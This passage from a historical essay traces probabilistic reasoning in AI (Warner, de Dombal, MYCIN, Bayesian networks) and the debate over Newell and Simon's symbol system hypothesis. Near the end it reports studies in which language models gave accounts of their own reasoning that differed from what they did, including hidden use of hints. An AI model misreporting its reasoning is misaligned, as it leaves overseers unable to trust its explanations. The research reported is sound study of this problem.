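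### Why McCarthy and Hayes left the numbers out

McCarthy and Hayes left probabilities out of their 1969 formalism because the numbers are not ordinarily available. For example, nobody has counted how often a person who looks up a number in the telephone book still has a telephone afterwards. They accepted that a program would eventually need to make statements about the probabilities of events, but they did not want a notation that required a probability for every statement.

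They also did not know how to attach probabilities to sentences containing "for all". "All birds can fly" has probability zero, because penguins cannot fly. Yet people rely on it with some confidence, because most birds do fly. They believe that a large proportion of birds can fly, which is different from believing to some degree that all birds can.

Under McCarthy and Hayes's tentative rules for the word "probably", anything that follows from probable premises is itself probable, however many premises there are. Consider a lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner. Each ticket will probably lose, so by these rules it is probable that every ticket will lose, although one is certain to win. McCarthy and Hayes expected that a system might reach contradictions like this, and proposed that it should then look for their source. Numerical probabilities avoid the contradiction, because each ticket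 has a one in a thousand chance of winning and those chances add up to certainty that one of them wins.

### Twenty findings

How many numbers would a program need? Suppose a doctor records 20 yes-or-no findings, such as whether the patient has a fever. They can combine in

2^20 = 1,048,576

ways. For full accuracy, the program needs the probability of every combination for each disease. A hospital would never see most of these combinations even once, so counting cases could not supply the numbers. This supports McCarthy and Hayes's objection.

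The standard way to reduce the number of probabilities is to assume that findings are independent among patients with the same disease. The program then needs only 20 probabilities per disease, one for each finding, and multiplies them to get the probability of a combination. Findings can still be correlated in the population as a whole. For example, fever and cough are correlated because influenza causes both. The assumption only requires that, among influenza patients, those with a cough are no more likely to have a fever than those without a cough.

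This assumption is often false, and the program then counts the same evidence twice. In the earlier example, suppose the laboratory reports one test result under two names. A program that treats the two reports as independent findings will give the patient a 50 per cent chance of having the disease, when the correct figure is still 9 per cent.

### Heart disease in Utah

Some researchers had been applying probability to diagnosis since the 1950s. In *Reasoning foundations of medical diagnosis* (1959), Robert Ledley and Lee Lusted explained to readers of *Science* how doctors could combine symbolic logic, probability and value theory. Doctors can use logic to rule out diseases that are incompatible with the findings, Bayes's rule to rank the rest, and value theory to weigh the benefits and harms of each treatment.

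Homer Warner and his colleagues in Salt Lake City applied Bayes's rule to congenital heart disease in *A Mathematical Approach to Medical Diagnosis* (Warner, Toronto et al., 1961). They chose this field because catheter studies or surgery could later establish the correct diagnosis. Their table had 33 diagnoses, one of which was "normal", and 50 findings, including age groups, heart murmurs and measurements from electrocardiograms. It therefore needed 1,650 probabilities for the findings and 33 for how common each diagnosis was. Without the assumption that findings were independent within each diagnosis, they would have needed probabilities for combinations of findings, and 50 yes-or-no findings have more than a thousand million million combinations.

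They demonstrated the calculation with two imaginary diseases and three findings:

| | Share of patients | Finding 1 | Finding 2 | Finding 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease A | 0.23 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Disease B | 0.77 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

A patient has findings 1 and 3 but not finding 2. For disease A, the product is 0.23 × 0.1 × (1 − 0.7) × 0.6, or about 0.004. For disease B, it is 0.77 × 0.8 × (1 − 0.2) × 0.5, or about 0.246. Dividing each product by their sum gives disease B a probability of about 98 per cent.

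The absence of a finding can matter as much as its presence. When the program used only the findings that were present in one real patient, it favoured tetralogy of Fallot, a combination of heart defects. When it also used the absent findings, it gave an 83 per cent probability to a narrowing at or near the pulmonary valve and 11 per cent to tetralogy of Fallot. Later studies and surgery confirmed the narrowing. The patient had complained of being short of breath when lying down, which is rare with this condition. Without that complaint, the probability of the narrowing would have been 97 per cent.

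Unreliable answers were a problem because a single answer could make so much difference. Warner and colleagues suspected that five of the findings, including chest pain and tiring easily, harmed the diagnosis as much as they helped it, because doctors found it hard to tell whether a patient had them. The team also had to watch for overlapping findings. Patients with severe cyanosis, a blue colour caused by lack of oxygen, tend to have clubbed fingers, so the team made clubbing part of the definition of severe cyanosis instead of listing it separately.

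The team took the numbers from published studies and the records of 1,035 patients who had come to their laboratory. Several of the diagnoses applied to only about one patient in a thousand, so the records could contain hardly any examples. For rare defects without adequate statistics, the team estimated the numbers from how the defect affects the body. McCarthy and Hayes were right that such numbers were often missing, but here experts could make informed guesses and replace them as cases accumulated.

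In 36 test cases, the program's most probable diagnosis was right at least as often as the diagnoses of three experienced cardiologists who had the same information. The team gave no exact scores and warned that so few cases could not establish the program's accuracy. The equation depends on the independence assumption, which can be false even if the table of single findings is perfect, so the team was wrong to think that a correct table and correct observations would always give correct probabilities.

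### Abdominal pain in Leeds

The surgeon F. T. de Dombal and his colleagues ran a larger test at the General Infirmary in Leeds, England, from January to December 1971. It involved 304 patients who came to hospital as emergencies with abdominal pain that had started within the past week. According to *Computer-Aided Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain*, a later commentary on the trial, the program used Bayes's rule to calculate probabilities for seven diseases. The figures used in the calculation came from real patients rather than from doctors' estimates.

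The researchers entered the findings that a registrar, a doctor of middle rank, had made on first seeing the patient. They did not show the program's diagnosis to the doctors, because it might have influenced the treatment. Then they compared all the diagnoses with the final one, which surgeons usually made during an operation:

| Who made the diagnosis | Correct |
|---|---|
| House surgeons, the most junior doctors (266 patients) | 72.2% |
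| Registrars | 77.0% |
| The most senior doctor on each case | 79.6% |
| The program | 91.8% |

The program identified 84 of the 85 cases of appendicitis, while the senior doctors identified 75. It mistook unexplained pain for appendicitis in 6 patients, compared with 27 for the senior doctors. Surgeons may have preferred to operate when in doubt, since an untreated appendix can burst, which would explain the unnecessary diagnoses but not why the doctors also missed more real cases. The comparison favored the senior doctors in one respect, because they often saw a patient hours later, when the signs had become clearer.

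Eight of the program's 25 failures involved patients with conditions that were not on its list of diseases, such as a bleeding ovarian cyst. The program could not suggest these conditions because it used Bayes's rule to divide all the probability among the listed diseases.

A trial in eight centres, published in 1986, tested whether such a system improved care. The doctors' initial diagnoses were right 65.3 per cent of the time during the trial, up from 45.6 per cent before it. The proportion of appendicitis patients whose appendix had burst fell from 23.7 to 11.5 per cent. The doctors also used standard forms to record their findings and received reports on their performance, so the calculation probably explains only part of the improvement.

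Independence is a crude assumption for abdominal pain, since findings such as tenderness and muscle guarding tend to occur together. The program could still do well because a diagnosis depends on which disease is ranked first, and the ranking is often right even when the probabilities are too extreme. The assumption matters more if a doctor wants to know whether the chance of appendicitis is 70 or 95 per cent.

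### MYCIN's certainty factors

Researchers who wrote rules also needed a way to handle uncertainty. Edward Shortliffe developed MYCIN at Stanford in the 1970s with Bruce Buchanan, who had worked on DENDRAL. MYCIN advised doctors on treating meningitis and bacterial infections of the blood. Specialists supplied its rules, and each rule had a number called a certainty factor. Under one well-known rule, an organism that is round, grows in chains and turns purple in a standard staining test is identified as a streptococcus with a certainty factor of 0.7.

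In *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors*, Adams identified the main practical obstacle to using Bayes's rule as a lack of data good enough to estimate the probabilities. The specialists were also unwilling to treat their numbers as probabilities. If 0.7 were the probability that the organism was a streptococcus, they would have to accept a probability of 0.3 that it was not. They meant only that the evidence supported the conclusion fairly strongly, not that it also gave some support to the opposite.

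Certainty factors range from −1, for definitely false, to +1, for definitely true. MYCIN handled them by a few simple rules:

- If a rule has several conditions, take the lowest of their factors. For conditions with 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, this is 0.6.
- Multiply the result by the rule's own factor. With 0.7, the conclusion gets 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42.
- If two rules support the same conclusion with factors x and y, combine them as x + y(1 − x).

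For 0.7 and 0.4, the last formula gives 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.82. The second rule closes 40 per cent of the gap between 0.7 and certainty. The order of the rules does not matter, and the result never exceeds 1. Multiplying factors along a chain of rules weakens the conclusion, so five rules with factors of 0.9 give 0.59 if the first premise is certain. A specialist could add a rule without recalculating anything else, which was a large part of the method's appeal.

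However, the formula contains assumptions about how the evidence fits together. Shortliffe and Buchanan had defined the factor for supporting evidence as the share of the remaining doubt that the evidence removes:

(P(disease | finding) − P(disease)) / (1 − P(disease))

On this definition, the combining formula is exact if the two findings are independent both among patients without the disease and in the population as a whole. The second condition usually fails when both findings are common signs of the disease, because they then occur together in the population more often than they would by chance.

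The test for the rare disease shows how large the error can be. One positive result raises the probability from 1 to about 9 per cent, which makes its certainty factor about 0.08. Combining two such results gives 0.08 + 0.08 × 0.92, or about 0.16, which corresponds to a probability of 17 per cent, whereas Bayes's rule gave 50 per cent. When findings largely repeat each other, the formula instead gives too high a probability.

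Certainty factors can also rank diseases in the wrong order, because they measure the change in belief and not the resulting belief. If evidence raises the probability of one disease from 1 to 50 per cent, its factor is about 0.49. If it raises the probability of another from 60 to 70 per cent, the factor is 0.25. The first disease is then ranked higher, although the second is more likely.

MYCIN nevertheless gave good advice. In a lecture on expert systems, McCarthy reported that it scored better than medical students and practising physicians and about as well as specialists in bacterial diseases. One reason is that its chains of rules were short. Another is that a single antibiotic often works against several organisms, so the treatment may be right even if the ranking is slightly wrong. MYCIN's performance is therefore good evidence for the specialists' rules but weaker evidence for the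 arithmetic.

McCarthy was more concerned about what MYCIN left out. For a patient with cholera bacteria in the intestines, the program recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die first from loss of fluids. MYCIN did not represent death or the course of an illness, so it could not account for this danger. If someone typed the name of a bacterium that was not in the program, it printed "unrecognized response". Better probabilities would not have fixed either problem. MYCIN never went into regular use, and experts McCarthy consulted disagreed about how close it was to being ready.

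### Bayesian networks

Pearl developed a different solution in the 1980s, which he described in his 1988 book *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems*. A programmer draws a diagram, called a Bayesian network, that shows which findings depend directly on which, instead of assuming that they are all independent. The network has a node for each uncertain fact and arrows between nodes, usually from causes to effects. Each node has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of the nodes with arrows pointing to it.

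The network for the lawn has three nodes, with arrows from "rain" and "sprinkler" to "wet grass". Suppose it rains on 20 per cent of days and the sprinkler runs on 10 per cent, independently of the rain. The grass is wet if either has happened and dry otherwise.

1. Before anyone looks at the grass, the probability of rain is 20 per cent.
2. The grass is dry on 0.8 × 0.9 = 72 per cent of days, so it is wet on 28 per cent. It is wet on all the rainy days. If the grass is wet, the probability of rain is therefore 0.20 / 0.28, or about 71 per cent.
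3. If the sprinkler was also on, the probability of rain goes back to 20 per cent, because the sprinkler would have made the grass wet anyway.

The absurd conclusion about the sprinkler and the rain no longer follows. Pearl called this effect "explaining away". Rules with certainty factors cannot reproduce it without a special rule for each such case, because each rule passes on its support regardless of other possible explanations.

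A missing arrow between two nodes means that they are assumed to be independent once certain other facts are known. In a network for Warner's patients, an arrow could lead from severe cyanosis to clubbed fingers. If clubbing depends only on cyanosis, a doctor who already knows about the cyanosis learns nothing more about the heart from the clubbing. The program therefore won't count the same evidence twice, and nobody has to merge the two findings.

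Such a network needs more numbers than assuming full independence would, but far fewer than the complete table. In a network of 20 yes-or-no facts, each with arrows from at most three others, every fact needs at most 2³ = 8 numbers, so the whole network needs at most 160. The complete table needs more than a million. In subjects where almost everything directly affects almost everything else, the network's tables become enormous again.

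Pearl found an efficient way to calculate the probabilities in networks that have no loops even when the direction of the arrows is ignored. Each node combines what it receives from its neighbours and passes the result on, and the work grows in proportion to the size of the network as long as the tables are small. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact calculation is NP-hard for networks with loops, meaning it is at least as hard as the satisfiability problem that Cook had studied. Exact calculation can therefore run into the same combinatorial explosion as the search for a proof, so programs often calculate approximate answers instead.

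### Replacing rules or extending them

One can read this history as a defeat for symbolic AI. True-or-false rules gave wrong answers to common questions about evidence, and certainty factors only partly fixed the problem. By the 1990s, most researchers working on uncertainty used probability. Their success also encouraged researchers to rely less on interviewing experts and more on counting cases, which eventually led to programs that learn nearly everything from data.

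But a Bayesian network also has much in common with the earlier programs. People choose the names of its nodes, and anyone can read the diagram, question an arrow or change a number. Experts supplied most of the structure of the first medical networks, as they had for MYCIN. A network also needs a closed list, so it cannot suggest a disease that has no node, just as the Leeds program could not diagnose an ovarian cyst.

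An ordinary Bayesian network is less expressive than McCarthy wanted. Like propositional logic, it deals with a fixed set of statements, so it needs a node for each bird to express that every bird has wings. Researchers later built languages that combine probabilities with objects, relations and "for all", and worked out how to distinguish statements about proportions from degrees of belief. These languages resolve McCarthy and Hayes's question about general sentences, though calculating with them can be very slow.

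Bayesian networks therefore seem better described as an extension of symbolic AI. A program using them no longer draws each conclusion separately and then treats it as settled, but its knowledge is still explicit and a person can inspect it. The objection about missing numbers held for everyday knowledge about telephones and taxis, but much less for hospitals that kept good records.

Programs built on language models can now give a probability even for events whose frequency nobody can count. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best forecasting bots on the platform Metaculus. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, far too little to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, they had led by about 20 points. The four best individual forecasters were still people, and a team of all 274 bots finished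 about 12 points per question behind the professionals.

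## The claim that symbol manipulation suffices for intelligence

Newell and Simon thought that the programs of the 1950s and 1960s supported a general law about intelligence, which they presented in their 1975 Turing Award lecture. The printed version, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976), states this law, the physical symbol system hypothesis, in one sentence: "A physical symbol system has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action."

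### Necessary and sufficient

A physical symbol system is a machine that holds symbols, joins them into expressions, and runs processes that create, change, copy and destroy expressions. Its expressions must be able to designate objects, which means that the system can use an expression to affect an object or to behave in a way that depends on the object. Some expressions must also designate processes that the system can carry out. A computer running LISP meets the definition. Newell and Simon used "general intelligent action" to mean action with the same scope as a person's, suited to the system's ends and to whatever situation it is in, within some limits of speed and complexity.

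The hypothesis makes two claims:

- Symbols are sufficient. Any physical symbol system that is large enough can be organised so that it shows general intelligence.
- Symbols are necessary. Any system that shows general intelligence, including a person, will turn out on analysis to be a physical symbol system.

Either claim could be true without the other. An intelligent machine that had no symbols would refute the claim that symbol manipulation is necessary for intelligence, but not the claim that it is sufficient. The sufficiency claim is harder to refute, because anyone can blame a program's failure on its size or organisation. A generally intelligent symbolic program would prove it, but nobody had built one.

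Newell and Simon offered the hypothesis as a summary of twenty years of practice. Researchers had repeatedly picked a task that seemed to need intelligence and written a program that could do it to some degree, starting with puzzles and games and going on to language, visual scenes and design. Newell and Simon took this as evidence that symbols are sufficient. If there were limits to this progress, they wrote, "they have not yet become apparent". For the claim that symbols are necessary, they relied on psychology, where programs had become the leading kind of theory about problem solving and long-term memory. They also pointed out that no rival theory specified a mechanism that could handle complex tasks.

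The evidence for sufficiency is weaker than the number of programs suggests. People had prepared each program's domain in advance, so even a hundred such programs would not show that a program could prepare a domain for itself. Newell and Simon acknowledged that how a system might construct its own representation of a new problem was still an open question. The lack of a rival was also a poor argument, since it partly reflected how little anyone had worked on one. Newell himself spent much of his later career on the problem of generality. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Allen Newell* (2024), he focused increasingly on the limitations and inflexibility that kept the early programs from growing into a general theory of the mind.

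### Thinking aloud

Much of the psychological evidence came from people who talked while they solved problems. In 1958 Newell and colleagues had argued that a program can be a theory of a person's behaviour, much as a differential equation is a theory of an electrical circuit. They treated a remark made during the work as behaviour, like circling an answer on a test, and did not want people to theorise about their own minds. They then asked whether a program would produce the same sequence.

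The task was a logic game. The subject saw twelve rules for rewriting formulas and had to turn one formula into another. In a session that Newell and Simon published in 1961, a student had to get from

(R implies not P) and (not R implies Q)

to

not (not Q and P)

They recorded the student's remarks, ran GPS on the same problem, and compared the two records step by step. The records agreed over long stretches. For example, both the student and GPS chose rule 6, which exchanges "A implies B" for "(not A) or B".

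Newell and Simon also listed five discrepancies. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, then at MIT, examined two of them in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965):

- Rule 8 allows a person who has "A and B" to keep A alone or B alone. The student considered both options together, while GPS went through a separate cycle for each. Newell and Simon suggested that the student might have taken them one at a time without mentioning it.
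- After using rule 6, the student remarked that he should have applied it only to the left-hand side, and went back to correct the step. GPS could only apply the rule to the formula it had now. Newell and Simon conceded that the student must have used some mechanism that GPS lacked.

A close match between a program's steps and a person's is better evidence about human thought than a correct answer. Wang's program proved all 52 theorems given to the Logic Theorist, but its steps look nothing like a student's, so a comparison with protocols (the records of what people said) would rule it out as a model of human thought. Wang's program also weakens an argument from 1958. Newell and colleagues had claimed strong support for their theory because only they had specified mechanisms that could do the task, but Wang specified different ones within two years.

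The protocols could not show what happened between the student's remarks. When GPS took a step that he did not mention, Newell and Simon could assume that he had taken it silently. They may have been right, but his silence is not evidence for the program. The choice of task is a bigger problem. The student was given formulas and rules for rewriting them, so he had to manipulate symbols. This does not show that his brain also manipulates symbols when he recognises a friend. Dreyfus made this point too, and it is stronger than his objection that a scientific law should have no exceptions, because few theories in psychology would meet that standard.

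### Four forecasts for 1967

On 14 November 1957 Simon told a banquet of operations researchers in Pittsburgh that there were now machines "that think, that learn and that create". He expected that in a "visible future" they would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind. The speech, published as Simon and Newell's *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958), contained four forecasts for the next ten years:

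| Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|
| A computer will be world chess champion, unless the rules bar it | Deep Blue beat the champion in 1997, 30 years after the deadline |
| A computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | The proof of the Robbins conjecture in 1996 is a good candidate, and the 2026 proof of the local smoothing conjecture clearly qualifies |
| A computer will write music that critics find of considerable aesthetic value | No agreed date, though in 1997 an audience in Oregon took a piece by David Cope's program for genuine Bach |
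| Most theories in psychology will be programs, or statements about programs | Never happened, although such theories became common in research on problem solving and memory |

Deep Blue and the program that proved the Robbins conjecture both worked by search and explicit rules. Simon and Newell were right that symbolic programs could do such things, but it took about three decades longer than they predicted. In 1958 they and Shaw wrote that "only moderate extrapolation" from existing programs was needed. But because of the combinatorial explosion, a program that plays legal chess may be very far from one that plays well.

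Enthusiasm made it hard to judge the field's progress. The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby praised Gelernter's program for finding a proof that he said the greatest mathematicians had missed for 2,000 years. The program proved that if two sides of a triangle are equal, so are the angles opposite them. It needed no extra line, because it showed that the triangle was congruent to its own mirror image. Dreyfus found that Pappus had published the same proof in about AD 300.

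### Dreyfus on skill and relevance

Dreyfus thought the slow progress had a deeper cause. One of his examples was a chess player who, thinking aloud for Simon, noticed that an enemy rook was undefended and then worked through the moves that might exploit this. Dreyfus called working through the moves "counting out" and accepted that computers could do it. But he asked why the player would switch to slow, conscious counting at just that point if he had found the rook by unconsciously examining one piece after another with some fast and accurate method. Dreyfus concluded that the player had first grasped the position as a whole. The rest of the board stayed at the edge of his awareness but influenced which part looked interesting.

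Hubert Dreyfus illustrated the problem of relevance with a bet on a horse race. A gambler usually considers the horse's age, its past results and its jockey, but occasionally something else decides the race, such as an allergy to goldenrod or a quarrel between the jockey and the owner. A program that checks every possible factor never finishes, and one that keeps to a fixed list will sometimes miss the factor that matters. Adding another program to select the relevant facts doesn't solve the problem, because that program also needs a standard of relevance. Newell, Shaw and Simon themselves sorted the twelve logic rules into eight "essential" and four "inessential" ones before giving GPS a way to plan.

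Language raised the same problem. "Stand near me" means one distance to a child in a crowd and another to a fellow scientist at a bomb test. People make the meaning only as precise as they need to, and Dreyfus thought a digital computer could not leave anything vague in this way. He predicted further success in simple formal tasks such as logic and checkers, limited success in chess, and none in handling everyday language or recognizing varied patterns.

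Dreyfus also warned against treating early success as a first step towards the goal, since a man who climbs a tree could likewise claim progress towards the moon. The warning is fair, but a few years of slow progress do not prove that there is a limit either. Dreyfus admitted that only experiments could show how far faster machines and better heuristics would go. He nevertheless wrote that "the boundary may be near", and by the end of the paper he made the claim without the "may".

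He conceded that the brain obeys the laws of physics, so a digital computer could in principle simulate it, and this concession later proved important. But he denied that this makes thinking a matter of following rules. A computer can calculate step by step how a chemical solution settles into equilibrium, though the solution itself takes no such steps. He thought simulating a brain was hopeless in practice, because nobody knew the equations and solving them would take far too long.

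In *Mind over Machine* (1986), Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, argued that people follow rules mainly when they are beginners. A learner driver changes gear at a speed the instructor has named, while an experienced driver responds to the whole situation without thinking of a rule. To test the idea on chess, they had the international master Julio Kaplan play at five seconds a move while adding numbers read to him at about one per second. He still held his own against a slightly weaker master.

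This is good evidence that fast, strong play does not need much conscious calculation, but it does not show that the brain uses no symbols. Simon had his own explanation, based on experiments he and William Chase published in 1973. After seeing a position from a real game for five seconds, a master could put back about 16 pieces correctly and a beginner about four. When the pieces were placed at random, the master lost his advantage. Simon inferred that masters have learned to recognise tens of thousands of familiar patterns, each linked to suitable moves, and that this recognition is what people call intuition. On his account, a symbolic program could store the patterns. But nobody could write most of them down, as Samuel had found with checkers champions.

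### Papert's reply

Seymour Papert answered for the MIT researchers in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus: A Budget of Fallacies* (1968). He accused Dreyfus of knowing almost nothing about programming and relying on papers that were years out of date.

Papert's strongest examples came from chess. Dreyfus had written that no program could play "even amateur chess", and that a ten-year-old had beaten Newell, Shaw and Simon's program in 1960. Papert arranged for Dreyfus to play Greenblatt's Mac Hack, and Dreyfus lost. A newsletter for AI researchers printed the game under Dreyfus's remark about amateur chess. Dreyfus protested that he had been describing the programs of 1965, not predicting anything. The remark was indeed a description, but he had also claimed that the boundary of what programs could do was near. Papert pointed out that if Mac Hack counted as a significant advance,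 Dreyfus's method of locating that boundary was unreliable. If it did not, the boundary lay beyond the ability of most human players, and researchers who hoped for ordinary human competence were not deluding themselves.

Several of Papert's other points concern the arguments themselves:

- Dreyfus compared the machine with an ideal human. A gambler who overlooks the jockey's quarrel also loses the bet, so the same failure cannot show that a program lacks human intelligence.
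- Dreyfus thought that a program would go round in a circle if each word's meaning depended on the meanings of the others. But x + y = 101 and x − y = 99 also depend on each other, and a program can easily find that x is 100 and y is 1.
- Dreyfus had written that a checkers program could explore all possibilities as far as twenty moves ahead. With seven legal moves at each turn, that makes about 80 million billion sequences. At a million a second, one search would take some 2,500 years.
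- Dreyfus never asked whether a computer with a million times the capacity would do better.

The last objection has held up especially well, because the learned systems that eventually handled language and images needed enormous amounts of computing. The example of the equations is less convincing, since it shows only that mutual dependence is no obstacle once someone has written down all the variables and how they are related. Dreyfus and Bar-Hillel were asking how a program would cope without that description.

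Papert was also wrong about where progress would come from. He expected intelligence to emerge from large amounts of knowledge and well-defined operations on it. He dismissed as romantics people who hoped it would come from machines that organised themselves or began with random connections. Modern neural networks begin with random connection strengths, and training organises them.

Dreyfus was right that the forecasts for 1967 would fail, that experts often cannot state what they know as rules, and that hand-written rules would not capture everyday language or perception. He was wrong about chess and about how close the field was to its limit. His most serious mistake was to conclude that if nobody could write the rules for everyday intelligence, no digital computer could achieve it. He expected it to need an entirely different kind of computer, but neural networks run on digital ones. Their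 programmers write a training procedure that contains no rules for recognising a chair or choosing the meaning of "pen".

In *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (1988), Dreyfus and Dreyfus described two schools that had competed since the 1950s, one based on problem solving and logic and the other on learning and statistics. They thought the second deserved another chance, but doubted that a neural network would generalise as people do unless it shared human needs and had a body like ours. Language models have since learned to answer questions on almost any subject from text alone, which counts against the need for a body.

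### Symbols inside neural networks

Language models now translate, write programs and prove theorems without hand-written rules for any of these tasks. This is strong evidence that general competence does not require people to program the symbols. It does not by itself refute Newell and Simon, because they wrote that an intelligent system would prove "upon analysis" to be a symbol system but did not specify how it had to acquire its symbols.

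A useful test of the hypothesis is whether a network develops internal parts that stand for things and that it can recombine, as LISP recombines expressions. It is not enough that the models run on digital computers, which manipulate bits. By that standard, any process that a computer can simulate would count as symbolic, and the hypothesis would be almost empty. Newell and Simon explicitly claimed more than that.

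Some researchers have found such parts. Yukang Yang and colleagues, in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), gave models short sequences that followed a pattern such as ABA or ABB, with arbitrary words in place of the letters. They traced three stages. Early parts of the network converted each word into something like a variable, which recorded the word's role in the pattern rather than its identity. Middle parts used these variables to predict the next one, and later parts looked up the word it stood for. When the researchers altered the activity at these stages, the answers changed accordingly. They concluded that the networks had learned a form of symbol processing.

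Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic reported mixed evidence in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Inside the model they found activity that represented Texas, and when they replaced it with the pattern for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This resembles a two-step deduction with a replaceable middle term. Addition worked differently. When the model added 36 and 59, one part of the network estimated the size of the sum while another computed the last digit, 5. Yet when the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described the school method of carrying the one.

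That answer bears on the old think-aloud studies, because the model's account was sensible but described a different calculation from the one it had performed. The comparison is imperfect, since the model gave its account afterwards and Simon's subjects talked as they worked. Current models also write out their reasoning as they go, but this is not fully reliable either. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues put hints about the answer into questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned it only 25 per cent of the time, compared with 39 per cent for DeepSeek R1.

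Other work suggests that networks can predict well without learning a compact law. Keyon Vafa and colleagues, in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), trained a network on simulated planetary orbits until it predicted them accurately. They then trained it further to output the forces on the planets and looked for a formula that fitted its answers. The formula did not resemble Newton's law of gravitation, and it changed from one sample of solar systems to another. The network had apparently learned many local regularities rather than one general equation. The network was small and its training set was narrow, so the result may not hold for large general models.

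### The case for combining the two

Advocates of neuro-symbolic AI want to combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. The psychologist Gary Marcus, who has argued for this since the 1990s, found support in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple. They tested reasoning models on puzzles that included the Tower of Hanoi and a river crossing, both similar to problems that GPS had solved. The models solved small towers but failed completely by about ten disks, which take 1,023 moves. They did no better when the instructions included the method. A short conventional program solves the puzzle for any number of disks.

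Alex Lawsen objected in a reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), that the test partly measured how much text a model could write. Some of the river puzzles also had no solution, so no model could have passed them. When Lawsen asked models for a program to print the moves for 15 disks, they wrote correct ones. Marcus and his critics can both cite this result, because the models evidently had the general method but carried it out reliably only when a machine that follows explicit rules ran it for them.

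Later in 2025 Elliot Meyerson and colleagues used language models to solve a 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* describes how an ordinary program divided the task into single moves and asked the models for each one repeatedly until one answer led the vote by a set margin. The models produced every move, while the hand-written program kept their mistakes from accumulating.

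In a July 2025 essay, Marcus argued that companies had already adopted the hybrid approach without admitting it, because their best models use programming languages and other symbolic tools. This describes many systems accurately, but it supports the symbolic tradition less than he suggests, since the network usually decides what to calculate, writes the code and interprets the result. People had to do those jobs for GPS. In mathematics, general models no longer need a symbolic partner like AlphaGeometry's to solve an Olympiad geometry problem, but OpenAI still had Lean check the proof of the local smoothing conjecture.
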